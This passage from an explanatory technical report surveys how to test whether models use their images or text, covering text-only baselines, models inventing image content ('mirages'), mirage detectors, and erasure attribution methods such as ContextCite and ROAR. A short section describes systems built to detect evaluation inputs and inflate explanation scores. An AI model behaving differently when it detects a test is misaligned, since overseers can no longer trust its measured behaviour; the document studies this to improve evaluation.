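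A mirage is invented evidence, so it isn't a bypass, but it shows that a model can write a convincing visual description from the question alone. Such a description is therefore poor evidence that the model used an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of mirages inside models, notes that the output alone can't reveal one when the image is present.

### Benchmark scores without the images

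Benchmark makers know that some image questions can be answered without the image, and they try to remove those questions. For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had biologists write questions about microscope images, which a language model turned into multiple-choice form. GPT-4o scored 93% on the first versions without the images, because many of the wrong options were vague or easy to rule out with general knowledge. The researchers then used language models to find these shortcuts and rewrite the questions.

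*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used four text-only models to filter a set of college-level questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers dropped any question that at least three models got right more than five times. One question in the original set asked for the stages of a viral infection labeled in a figure. Llama 3 70B replied that it could not see the image, but it correctly picked the option that listed the stages in their standard order.

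Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models from 2025 on these two benchmarks and four others, with and without the images or videos, using the same prompts. Without them, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The average share kept on each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range. The prompts named the benchmark, which may have helped. In a separate check, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, and the researchers suspect that models learn a benchmark's patterns from copies in their training data.

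They also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Counts from their later analysis aren't always consistent with this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The counts may come from a different run.

The researchers also trained a partial-input baseline, a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen 2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the benchmark before this training.

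The text model could learn from 100,000 examples how ReXVQA's questions and options give away the answers. The radiologists presumably had no such practice, so the result doesn't mean that the model is better at radiology. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the image. In one, they left it out and kept the prompt the same. In the other, they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and to take its best guess and write down its reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower with the added instructions on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without them in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

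This affects how testers should word an ablation. Telling the model to guess changes q as well as removing e, so the test no longer isolates the effect of the image. Testers usually want to know what the model would have answered if it had ignored the image, and in that case the prompt would not have told it to guess. Benchmark makers who use an explicit guessing prompt to filter out questions that models can answer without the image may miss some of them.

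The explanation for the drop is less certain. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image also draws on hidden patterns in the questions, while a model that is told to guess will reason more cautiously from the text. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from the scores rather than observing it. The result comes from one model, and they report no control run with a neutral extra sentence. Asking for a written reason could also have changed the scores.

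Silent removal is also an imperfect test, because the prompt still refers to an image that isn't there. If the model declines to answer because the image is missing, it gets no credit, which makes the question look more dependent on the image than it is. The benchmark prompts reduced this problem by requiring the model to choose an option.

### What a guesser would score

The share of normal accuracy that a model keeps without images is only meaningful when compared with the share it would keep by guessing. With four options, random guessing scores 25%, so a model whose normal accuracy is 80% would keep 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31 of it. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, it would keep 0.63. One of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions in the version used here, which may partly explain why medical benchmarks look so easy to answer without images.

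Subtracting chance from both scores fixes this:

corrected share = (a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c),

where a₀ is accuracy without images, a₁ is accuracy with them and c is chance accuracy. A guesser gets 0, and a model that does equally well without images gets 1. Asadi and colleagues don't make this correction, but they published enough figures to calculate it for three models on three benchmarks.

The value of c depends on the number of options. Burgess and colleagues give a random score of 22.0% for MicroVQA, which implies a mix of four-option and five-option questions. Asadi and colleagues list five options for MedXpertQA-MM, the image questions from *MedXpertQA* (2025), so chance is 20%. They used a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, where chance is about 25%.

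| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
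| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The average share falls from 0.63 to 0.46. Without images, all three models still do better than guessing, but on average more than half of their performance above guessing requires the images. The corrected values for Gemini 3 Pro could be somewhat low if it declined to answer some questions.

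Chance also affects B-Clean, the method Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning up a benchmark. Each model under comparison answers every question without the image. The tester removes any question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images included. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

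Three models that guessed independently would also remove many questions, because the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% with four options and 1 − (4/5)³ = 49% with five.

| Benchmark | Options | Removed by three guessers | Removed by B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | Four or five | about 52% | 77.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Five | 49% | 74.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | Four | 58% | 75.3% |

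The 74% to 77% of questions that B-Clean removes is therefore not an estimate of how many give away their answers. Adding models makes this problem worse, since ten models guessing at random would remove 94% of a four-option benchmark. Adding answer options reduces it. Yue and colleagues also made a version of MMMU-Pro with up to ten options, where random guessing scores 12.8% and three models guessing at random would remove only about 34% of questions.

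There is little sign that the same MicroVQA questions gave away their answers to all three models, perhaps because the rewriting had removed the obvious giveaways. B-Clean removed 77% of the questions, close to the 79% it would have removed if the models' successes were unrelated. If the models had mostly succeeded on the same questions, it would have removed little more than the best single model's share, which was 45%.

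Repeated trials reduce the effect of luck. Under Yue and colleagues' filtering rule, a model has to answer a question correctly more than five times out of ten. A random guesser with four options does this about 2% of the time, and three guessers out of four almost never do it on the same question. Even if each model stuck to one randomly chosen option for all ten trials, the filter would remove only about 5% of questions by luck.

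Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even those comparisons can be unreliable. Two pairs of models swapped ranks after cleaning, but the final gaps were only about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA, the three models scored between 15% and 23% on the remaining questions with images, roughly what guessing would give.

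### Whether the model uses an image that is there

As with text, a model's success without an image doesn't show that it ignores the image when given one. Asadi and colleagues accept this and don't claim that models never use images. In their results, images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA by 18 points, so the images must have changed many of its answers.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this more directly by asking questions with an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) or a wrong image of a different kind. They counted a response as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image showed. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate was 74% with black images, 38% with wrong images of the same kind and 24% with those of a different kind. A model that ignored its images would have had about the same rate in all three cases.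 This model often answers as if a black image were a real one, but it also responds to the content of real images.

To run a swap test on a particular answer, a tester could use image pairs like those Goyal and colleagues collected. The tester would also have to replace any crops or enlargements an agent had made.

### Why training does little to prevent it

Ahmed and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why models learn to do without images. Training reduces a model's average loss, −log p(A | Q, V), where Q is the question, V is the image and A is the correct answer. The best possible model that uses the image has an average loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). Ignoring the image therefore costs

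H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. It is the same idea as usable information, but with no limit on what the model can compute.

Removing the image increases the loss only slightly if the question nearly determines the answer. In the original VQA data, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.14 bits on these questions, so reading every image perfectly can reduce the loss by at most 0.14 bits. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could reduce the loss by a full bit.

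The proof shows that a model can ignore images and still come close to the lowest loss on such data. It doesn't show that training produces such a model, because using the image still lowers the loss slightly whenever it adds information. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training favors the text because the language part of the model has already learned a great deal before training on images begins. Across the ten kinds of image question they studied, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

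They also point out that ordinary training data contains no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't discourage mirages. They suggest that the model responds as if it had been given an image likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the invented diagnoses are so often serious. They assume, but do not prove, that models behave this way.

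### Declining to answer and withholding answers

Models can learn to decline when they lack the right image. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on questions with their proper images and on the same questions with black or wrong images, where the correct response was to decline. They ran some models more than once. Between 45% and 88% of responses to black or wrong images were mirages before this training, and between 3% and 18% were afterward.

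The trained models also declined more questions with valid images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four training runs. In one run of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44% of valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 36%.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on black images and valid ones eliminated mirages on black images, but the mirage rate on wrong images of the same kind was still 92%. A tester who used only black images would have concluded that the problem was gone. General training in refusing unanswerable questions, without any wrong images, left the overall mirage rate at 77%.

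Another option is to leave the model alone and check whether the image fits the question before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, a separate model that gives matching images and text similar representations. The detector divides the image into patches and, at each layer of CLIP, measures how similar the ten best-matching patches are to the question. Its score combines this similarity in the later layers, how much it rises from earlier layers, and the overall match between image and question. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer.

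They tested the detector with 14 vision-language models on about 19,000 inputs, split equally among correct images, wrong images of the same kind, wrong images of a different kind and black images. Their mirage rate is the share of *all* inputs for which the system wrongly lets an answer through. Since a quarter of the inputs are valid, it can't exceed 75%. Without a detector, it ranged from 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.0%, so the models answered between 76% and 100% of the invalid inputs without expressing doubt. The detector reduced the rate to 7.5%, or one in ten invalid inputs. Adding further signals, including the model's own judgment of whether the image was relevant, reduced it to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

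Most of this success comes from easy cases. The alignment score did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.497) when the wrong image was another chest X-ray from ReXVQA. A hospital might make this kind of mistake by attaching the wrong patient's scan. Tracking similarity across layers also adds little, since the overall match between image and question worked about as well by itself.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their training method with a detector based on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both approaches still produced mirages on 6% of invalid inputs. The trained model answered 45% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the detector setup, because a detector can only discard answers, including correct ones.

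Both methods deal with missing or mismatched images. A detector that checks whether the image fits the question will still let an answer through when the image is the right one but the model ignored it. Asadi and colleagues propose running the model with and without the image and flagging answers that stay the same. They report that a related system for heart images, which also checks answers against altered inputs, eliminated mirages without reducing diagnostic accuracy. But a system that withheld every unchanged answer would also discard correct diagnoses that the model could have guessed without the image.

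## Erasing words or pixels and measuring the change

Removing a whole image or passage shows whether an answer depends on it, but not which part matters. If removing a chest X-ray changes a model's diagnosis, the model may have used the lungs or a hospital's mark in the corner. To narrow this down, a tester can use *erasure*: deleting or masking chosen words or pixels in a single example, running the same trained model again and measuring how much its output changes. Researchers also erase internal activations and steps of a model's written reasoning, but words and pixels are the simplest case.

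### Covering one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognized objects or guessed them from their surroundings. They moved a gray square across a photo and recorded, at each position, the probability the network gave to the correct label. This method, called *occlusion*, produces a map of the areas where covering the photo lowers that probability. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and not the ball.

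In a photo of a car, the strongest internal feature examined responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Part of an input can therefore cause a lot of activity inside a network without much affecting the answer. The paper's three photos illustrate the method but are too few to show how often the network relied on the object.

The equivalent for text is *leave-one-out*, which removes one word at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, an earlier paper by the group that built the code-word dataset, write the importance of word i as

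p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i),

where x is the whole input and y is the answer the model gave to it. A sentence of n words needs n extra runs.

Covering one small area at a time can miss evidence that is spread over a larger one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many areas at once. Their method makes thousands of copies of a photo, darkens a random half of each, and runs the classifier on all of them. A pixel's importance is the average probability of the label over the copies that leave the pixel visible:

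S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

where λ is a pixel, I is the image, M is a random mask with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and f is the model's probability for the label. The masks start as 7-by-7 grids and are then enlarged and smoothed, because hiding pixels independently would need far more samples and can disturb a classifier in odd ways. One photo of several sheep led a classifier to report a cow as well. The map for "cow" picked out the one black sheep.

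### Deletion and insertion curves

Different methods produce different maps for the same photo, so researchers need a way to tell which map is right. Asking people doesn't work because, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a classifier might recognize a car partly by the road. A map that highlights the road would then be correct, but comparing it with a box that someone drew around the car would count the road as an error.

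They propose two tests that use only the model. For the *deletion curve*, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the label against the share of pixels removed. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For the *insertion curve*, the tester starts with a heavily blurred photo and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

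These are the areas for one classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photos:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's internals) | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

LIME also runs the model on randomly masked copies of the photo, but it hides whole segments and fits a linear model to the results.

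The deletion and insertion curves can favor different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favors sharp maps, while insertion favors more spread-out ones. The paper argues for deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photo, whereas insertion starts from an image unlike any real one.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. Let r be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

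comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r),

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r only).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a value near zero means the highlighted words alone leave the model about as confident as the full text did.

In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), a model gives the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words, the probability falls to 0.4. Suppose it is 0.65 for the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05.

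The two scores are most informative together:

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | The model needs these words, and they are enough |
| High | High | The model needs these words along with others |
| Near zero | Near zero | These words are enough, but so is the rest of the text |
| Near zero | High | The model made little use of these words |

The third row can also describe a model that would give the same answer to an empty page. Sufficiency can't detect this, because any words are enough for a model that ignores its input. This seems to have happened on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about encyclopedia passages. Words that DeYoung and colleagues picked at random had a sufficiency of 0.005, better than the 0.022 for words chosen by the model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to later calculations. The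 model did poorly on the task, with an F1 score of 0.471 out of 1. A tester should therefore also measure the prior answer, p(y | ∅), and the scores of randomly chosen words.

To avoid depending on one cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On movie reviews, they got these results for a model based on BERT:

| How the words were chosen | Agreement with people's choices | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
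|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each word's representation would change the output. Attention agreed best with people's choices, but removing LIME's words lowered the model's confidence more. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. LIME has an advantage in the removal test, though, because it finds important words by masking parts of the input, which is much like how the benchmark scores them.

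### Two sources that each suffice

Leave-one-out fails when evidence is redundant, such as when the refund agent has both an account record and a bank statement that show the double charge. The table gives invented probabilities of approval, first for an agent that needs only one source and then for an agent that needs both.

| Evidence present | Either source is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
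| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Record only | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Statement only | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first case, removing both the record and the statement lowers the probability by 0.80, but removing either one alone leaves it at 0.95. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sources a score of zero, and a tester might conclude that the agent ignores its evidence.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a fairer score. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. If the record comes first, it raises the probability from 0.15 to 0.95, a contribution of 0.80. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40, and so is the statement's. In general, with n sources,

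φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of sources that excludes i, |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when only the sources in S are present.

A Shapley value doesn't show how the sources combine. When both are necessary, each one adds nothing if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so each gets 0.40. Each also gets 0.40 when either source is enough on its own, although losing one would stop the refund only when both are necessary. Leave-one-out does distinguish the cases, because each source scores 0.80 when both are necessary and 0 when either is enough. Any single score per source leaves out information, so a tester with few sources should report the probability for every subset.

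Exact Shapley values are difficult to compute because they require a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n sources, whereas leave-one-out takes only n + 1 runs. Ten sources require 1,024 runs, and twenty require more than a million. Removing every pair takes fewer runs, at 4,753 for 98 sentences, but misses a fact that appears three times because one copy always remains. In practice, testers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which sources can be added.

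### ContextCite: scoring the sentences in a model's context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt random erasure to language models that answer from supplied text. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a few dozen copies of the context, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying in each copy.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability p that the model would produce its original response word for word. The model doesn't write a new response.
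4. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and are easier to fit with a straight line.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are sentences if only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need a run for each sentence.

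Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently did better than gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close to it on Llama but did badly on Phi. In another test, the context included planted text that told the model what to answer. When the model gave that answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

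ContextCite's scores measure how much each sentence caused the model to make a statement, not whether the sentence supports it, so a sentence that the model misread should also get a high score. If the model answered from memory, no sentence should get a high score, so low scores throughout are a possible sign that the model ignored the text it was given.

Evidence can also appear to be ignored because it is repeated. Suppose five sentences in a set of news articles state the same fact, and any one of them is enough to support the output. If each copy of the articles leaves out each sentence with probability 1/2, only one copy in 32 will leave out all five on average. A test with 32 runs has a 36% chance of never producing such a copy, and all five sentences would then appear not to matter. Dropping more than half of the sentences, or grouping those that state the same fact, would reduce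 this problem.

The linear model also assumes that the effects of sentences add up. They nearly did in an example about the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences mattered and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each separately. They don't in the refund example with redundant sources. An additive fit to those four log-odds, without LASSO's penalty, predicts that approval drops from 98% to 86% when one source is removed, but it only drops to 95%.

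When ContextCite scores one statement in a longer response, it keeps the text before that statement fixed. If that text already contains the same fact, it can hide the effect of removing the fact's source, as in tests of search agents. ContextCite also needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Inputs that look broken

Erasing words or pixels creates inputs unlike the model's training data (distribution shift), so a drop in confidence may not reflect lost evidence. Most studies of this problem used image and text classifiers that are small by current standards. Their percentages don't apply to today's models, but the problem comes from the design of the tests, so it could affect newer models too.

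Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photos and ran ResNet-50 on the altered photos. As they covered more patches, the model's predictions shifted toward a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the black squares looked like those things. With a quarter of the photo covered, the predictions had little to do with the original subject. They often changed even when the covered patches were in unimportant areas.

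They then tested a vision transformer, which handles an image as a set of separate patches. It can process a photo with some patches missing, so nothing has to be painted over them. This model often kept its original answer when large parts were missing, and when its answer changed, it usually chose a related one.

The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50, filling the hidden areas with each of eight colors, and compared the top-ranked areas for each of the 28 pairs of colors. The rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. Jain and colleagues also removed the areas that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the model's answer changed. On ResNet-50, removing randomly chosen areas changed the answer about as often as removing LIME's. On the transformer, removing LIME's areas changed it clearly more often than removing random ones.

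Removing words from a sentence is mechanically easy, unlike removing objects from a photo, as Jain and colleagues say, but the resulting sentence is also unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing random words from two datasets, SNLI and a set of movie-review sentences. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy must come from the method of removal.

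The best ways to erase a word were to replace it with a special mask symbol, which both models had seen in their original training, and to block the model's attention to it. Replacing a word's numerical representation with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask symbol. Deleting the word was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible replacement words from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best method, even though it should produce the most natural sentences. This may be because a plausible word can also change the meaning.

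Deleting whole sentences or documents from a modern language model's context is probably less disruptive, because these models regularly process contexts of different lengths. A deletion can still leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, or a question about "the attached record" with no record attached.

Hase and colleagues disagree with the usual account of the problem. They argue that, for a given model and input, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. The problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. If a model never saw a mask symbol in training, its response to one depends largely on chance, such as the random numbers that training started from.

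They address this by also training the model on erased inputs. They pair every training example with a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, and give both the same label. This raised accuracy on erased inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average.

It also lowered comprehensiveness. When Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words in BoolQ for the set whose removal had the largest effect, comprehensiveness averaged 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for the retrained ones. They attribute such drops to the removal of distribution shift. But training on fragments with the original label also teaches a model to guess from whatever remains, and some of the drop may come from that. If so, the ordinary models' score was less inflated than it seems.

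### Retraining on erased data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, take retraining further in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". To test a method for ranking pixels, they use it to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replace the top-ranked share with the average color. They then train models from scratch on the altered images. A good ranking puts the most useful pixels first, so removing them should sharply reduce these models' accuracy.

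A control run with randomly chosen pixels shows how much retraining matters. ResNet-50 normally scored 76.7% on ImageNet, but it scored 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. New models trained on such images scored 63.5%, a loss of only 13 points, so most of the original model's 76-point loss came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

ROAR also changed which explanation methods looked good. Three popular ones, including plain gradients, seemed to work when the researchers didn't retrain the model. With retraining, they did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually did worse. Two methods that combine estimates from many noisy copies of an image (SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad) did much better than random.

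ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each version they tested. A more basic objection is that the new models are not the one under study and may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. A small score drop shows that the remaining pixels are enough for *some* model, which makes ROAR closer to a partial-input baseline than to a test of what one answer depended on.

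Hooker and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which only four of the 16 features contain information about the label. When they removed the 12 useless features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the useful features began to disappear. They take this to show that retraining gives the right result.

For the data, it does. But the formula also adds shared noise to all 16 features, so a model can use the 12 "useless" ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably depended on the 12, and if so, the test without retraining was right about it. The retrained models could cancel the noise using only the four useful features.

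Redundancy also remains a problem, because if several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

### What the shape of the mask gives away

A mask can reveal the answer it was supposed to hide. If a tester blacks out the amounts in the account record, the agent can still infer from the two black bars that there were two charges.

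In images, the outline of the hidden area can identify the object. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that models retrained for ROAR could use the positions of missing pixels as cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured how much these cues help in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They trained a classifier on masks with no image content for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. With masks from one explanation method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a model trained on the full photos.

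They describe the problem using mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the correct label, M the mask and x′ the image after the tester has filled the gaps. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information about the label in the altered image, which determines the ROAR score. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask by itself. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the filled areas are easy to see, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

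To fix this, Rong and colleagues make the filled areas hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors and add a little noise. Each direct neighbor has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal neighbor has a weight of 1/12. They solve for all the missing values together when neighboring pixels are also missing.

To test this, they ranked eight explanation methods in two ways. One test removed the most important pixels first, so accuracy should drop quickly if the method is good. The other removed the least important first, so accuracy should stay high. When they filled the removed pixels with a single color, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). One method came last among four in the first test and first in the second. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

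The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, compared with 0.15 or 0.09 when the filling was a single color. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining in their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), so it tests the original model. For one explanation method, ROAD takes 33 seconds and ROAR takes 65 minutes.

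ROAD doesn't remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) finds that both ROAR and ROAD tend to favor blurrier maps, so a high score may partly reflect how blurry the map is.

### What to put in the gap

No way of filling an erased area is neutral, and the best choice depends on the test. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photo on a plain background for a balloon. A blurred background reduces this problem, so they used one for the insertion test. For the deletion test, they used a constant color, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred area contained.

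For text, a tester can replace the erased part with an empty space, a mask symbol, a note such as "record unavailable", or a different but ordinary record. A note gives the model new information and may lead it to decline to answer. An ordinary record avoids strange inputs but turns the test into a swap test. Trying several replacements at least shows whether the test's conclusion depends on the choice.

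### Scores that a model can inflate

A model that can detect that part of its input is missing can behave differently during the test. To demonstrate an extreme case, Hsia and colleagues wrapped an ordinary classifier in a program that recognizes whether the input is a complete text, the highlighted words alone, or a text without its highlighted words. For a complete text, the program returns the classifier's usual answer. It reports full confidence in the original label when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when those words are removed.

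Neither the answers to complete texts nor their explanations change, but comprehensiveness on movie reviews does:

| How the words were chosen | Original classifier | With the added program |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words now score higher than the best method did on the original classifier. Combining the two measures doesn't help. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives p(y | r only) − p(y | x without r), which can't exceed 1, and the program raised this difference from 0.07 to 0.80 for attention weights.

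Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. An explanation can score well merely by encoding the answer, for example by highlighting a period for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

These systems, which were built to cheat, show that a high score is weak evidence when the developer had a reason to optimize it. This doesn't mean that ordinary models inflate their scores. A swap test is harder to cheat in this way because a replacement record can look as normal as the original.

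### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Erasure can also fail in the other direction, when a model stays confident although nothing useful remains. Feng and colleagues showed this with *input reduction*, repeatedly removing the least important word from a question or hypothesis as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They left the accompanying passage, premise or image unchanged.

The process reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The process also reduced a question about an image, "What color is the flower?", to "flower?" with almost no change in confidence.

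To find the shortest fragments, the researchers tried several removal orders for each example. The fragments averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. People answered much worse from these fragments than from the originals, with scores falling from 81 to 32 on SQuAD and from 76% to 41% on VQA. When asked to choose between a reduced question and one with randomly deleted words, they showed little preference on most tasks.

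This is a serious problem for sufficiency. The word "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is an excellent score even though the word explains nothing. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched for the best-scoring words in reports of medical trials. Their best search method averaged −0.21, so the models were on average 21 points more confident in their answers when they saw only the selected fragments.

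Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. Bypass is another possible explanation. If the passage contains only one thing that looks like an answer, the model may not need most of the question to find it. Reduction can't separate these explanations, because the answer and the confidence stay the same in both cases. A swap test, which pairs the same passage with a different, complete question, could help separate them.

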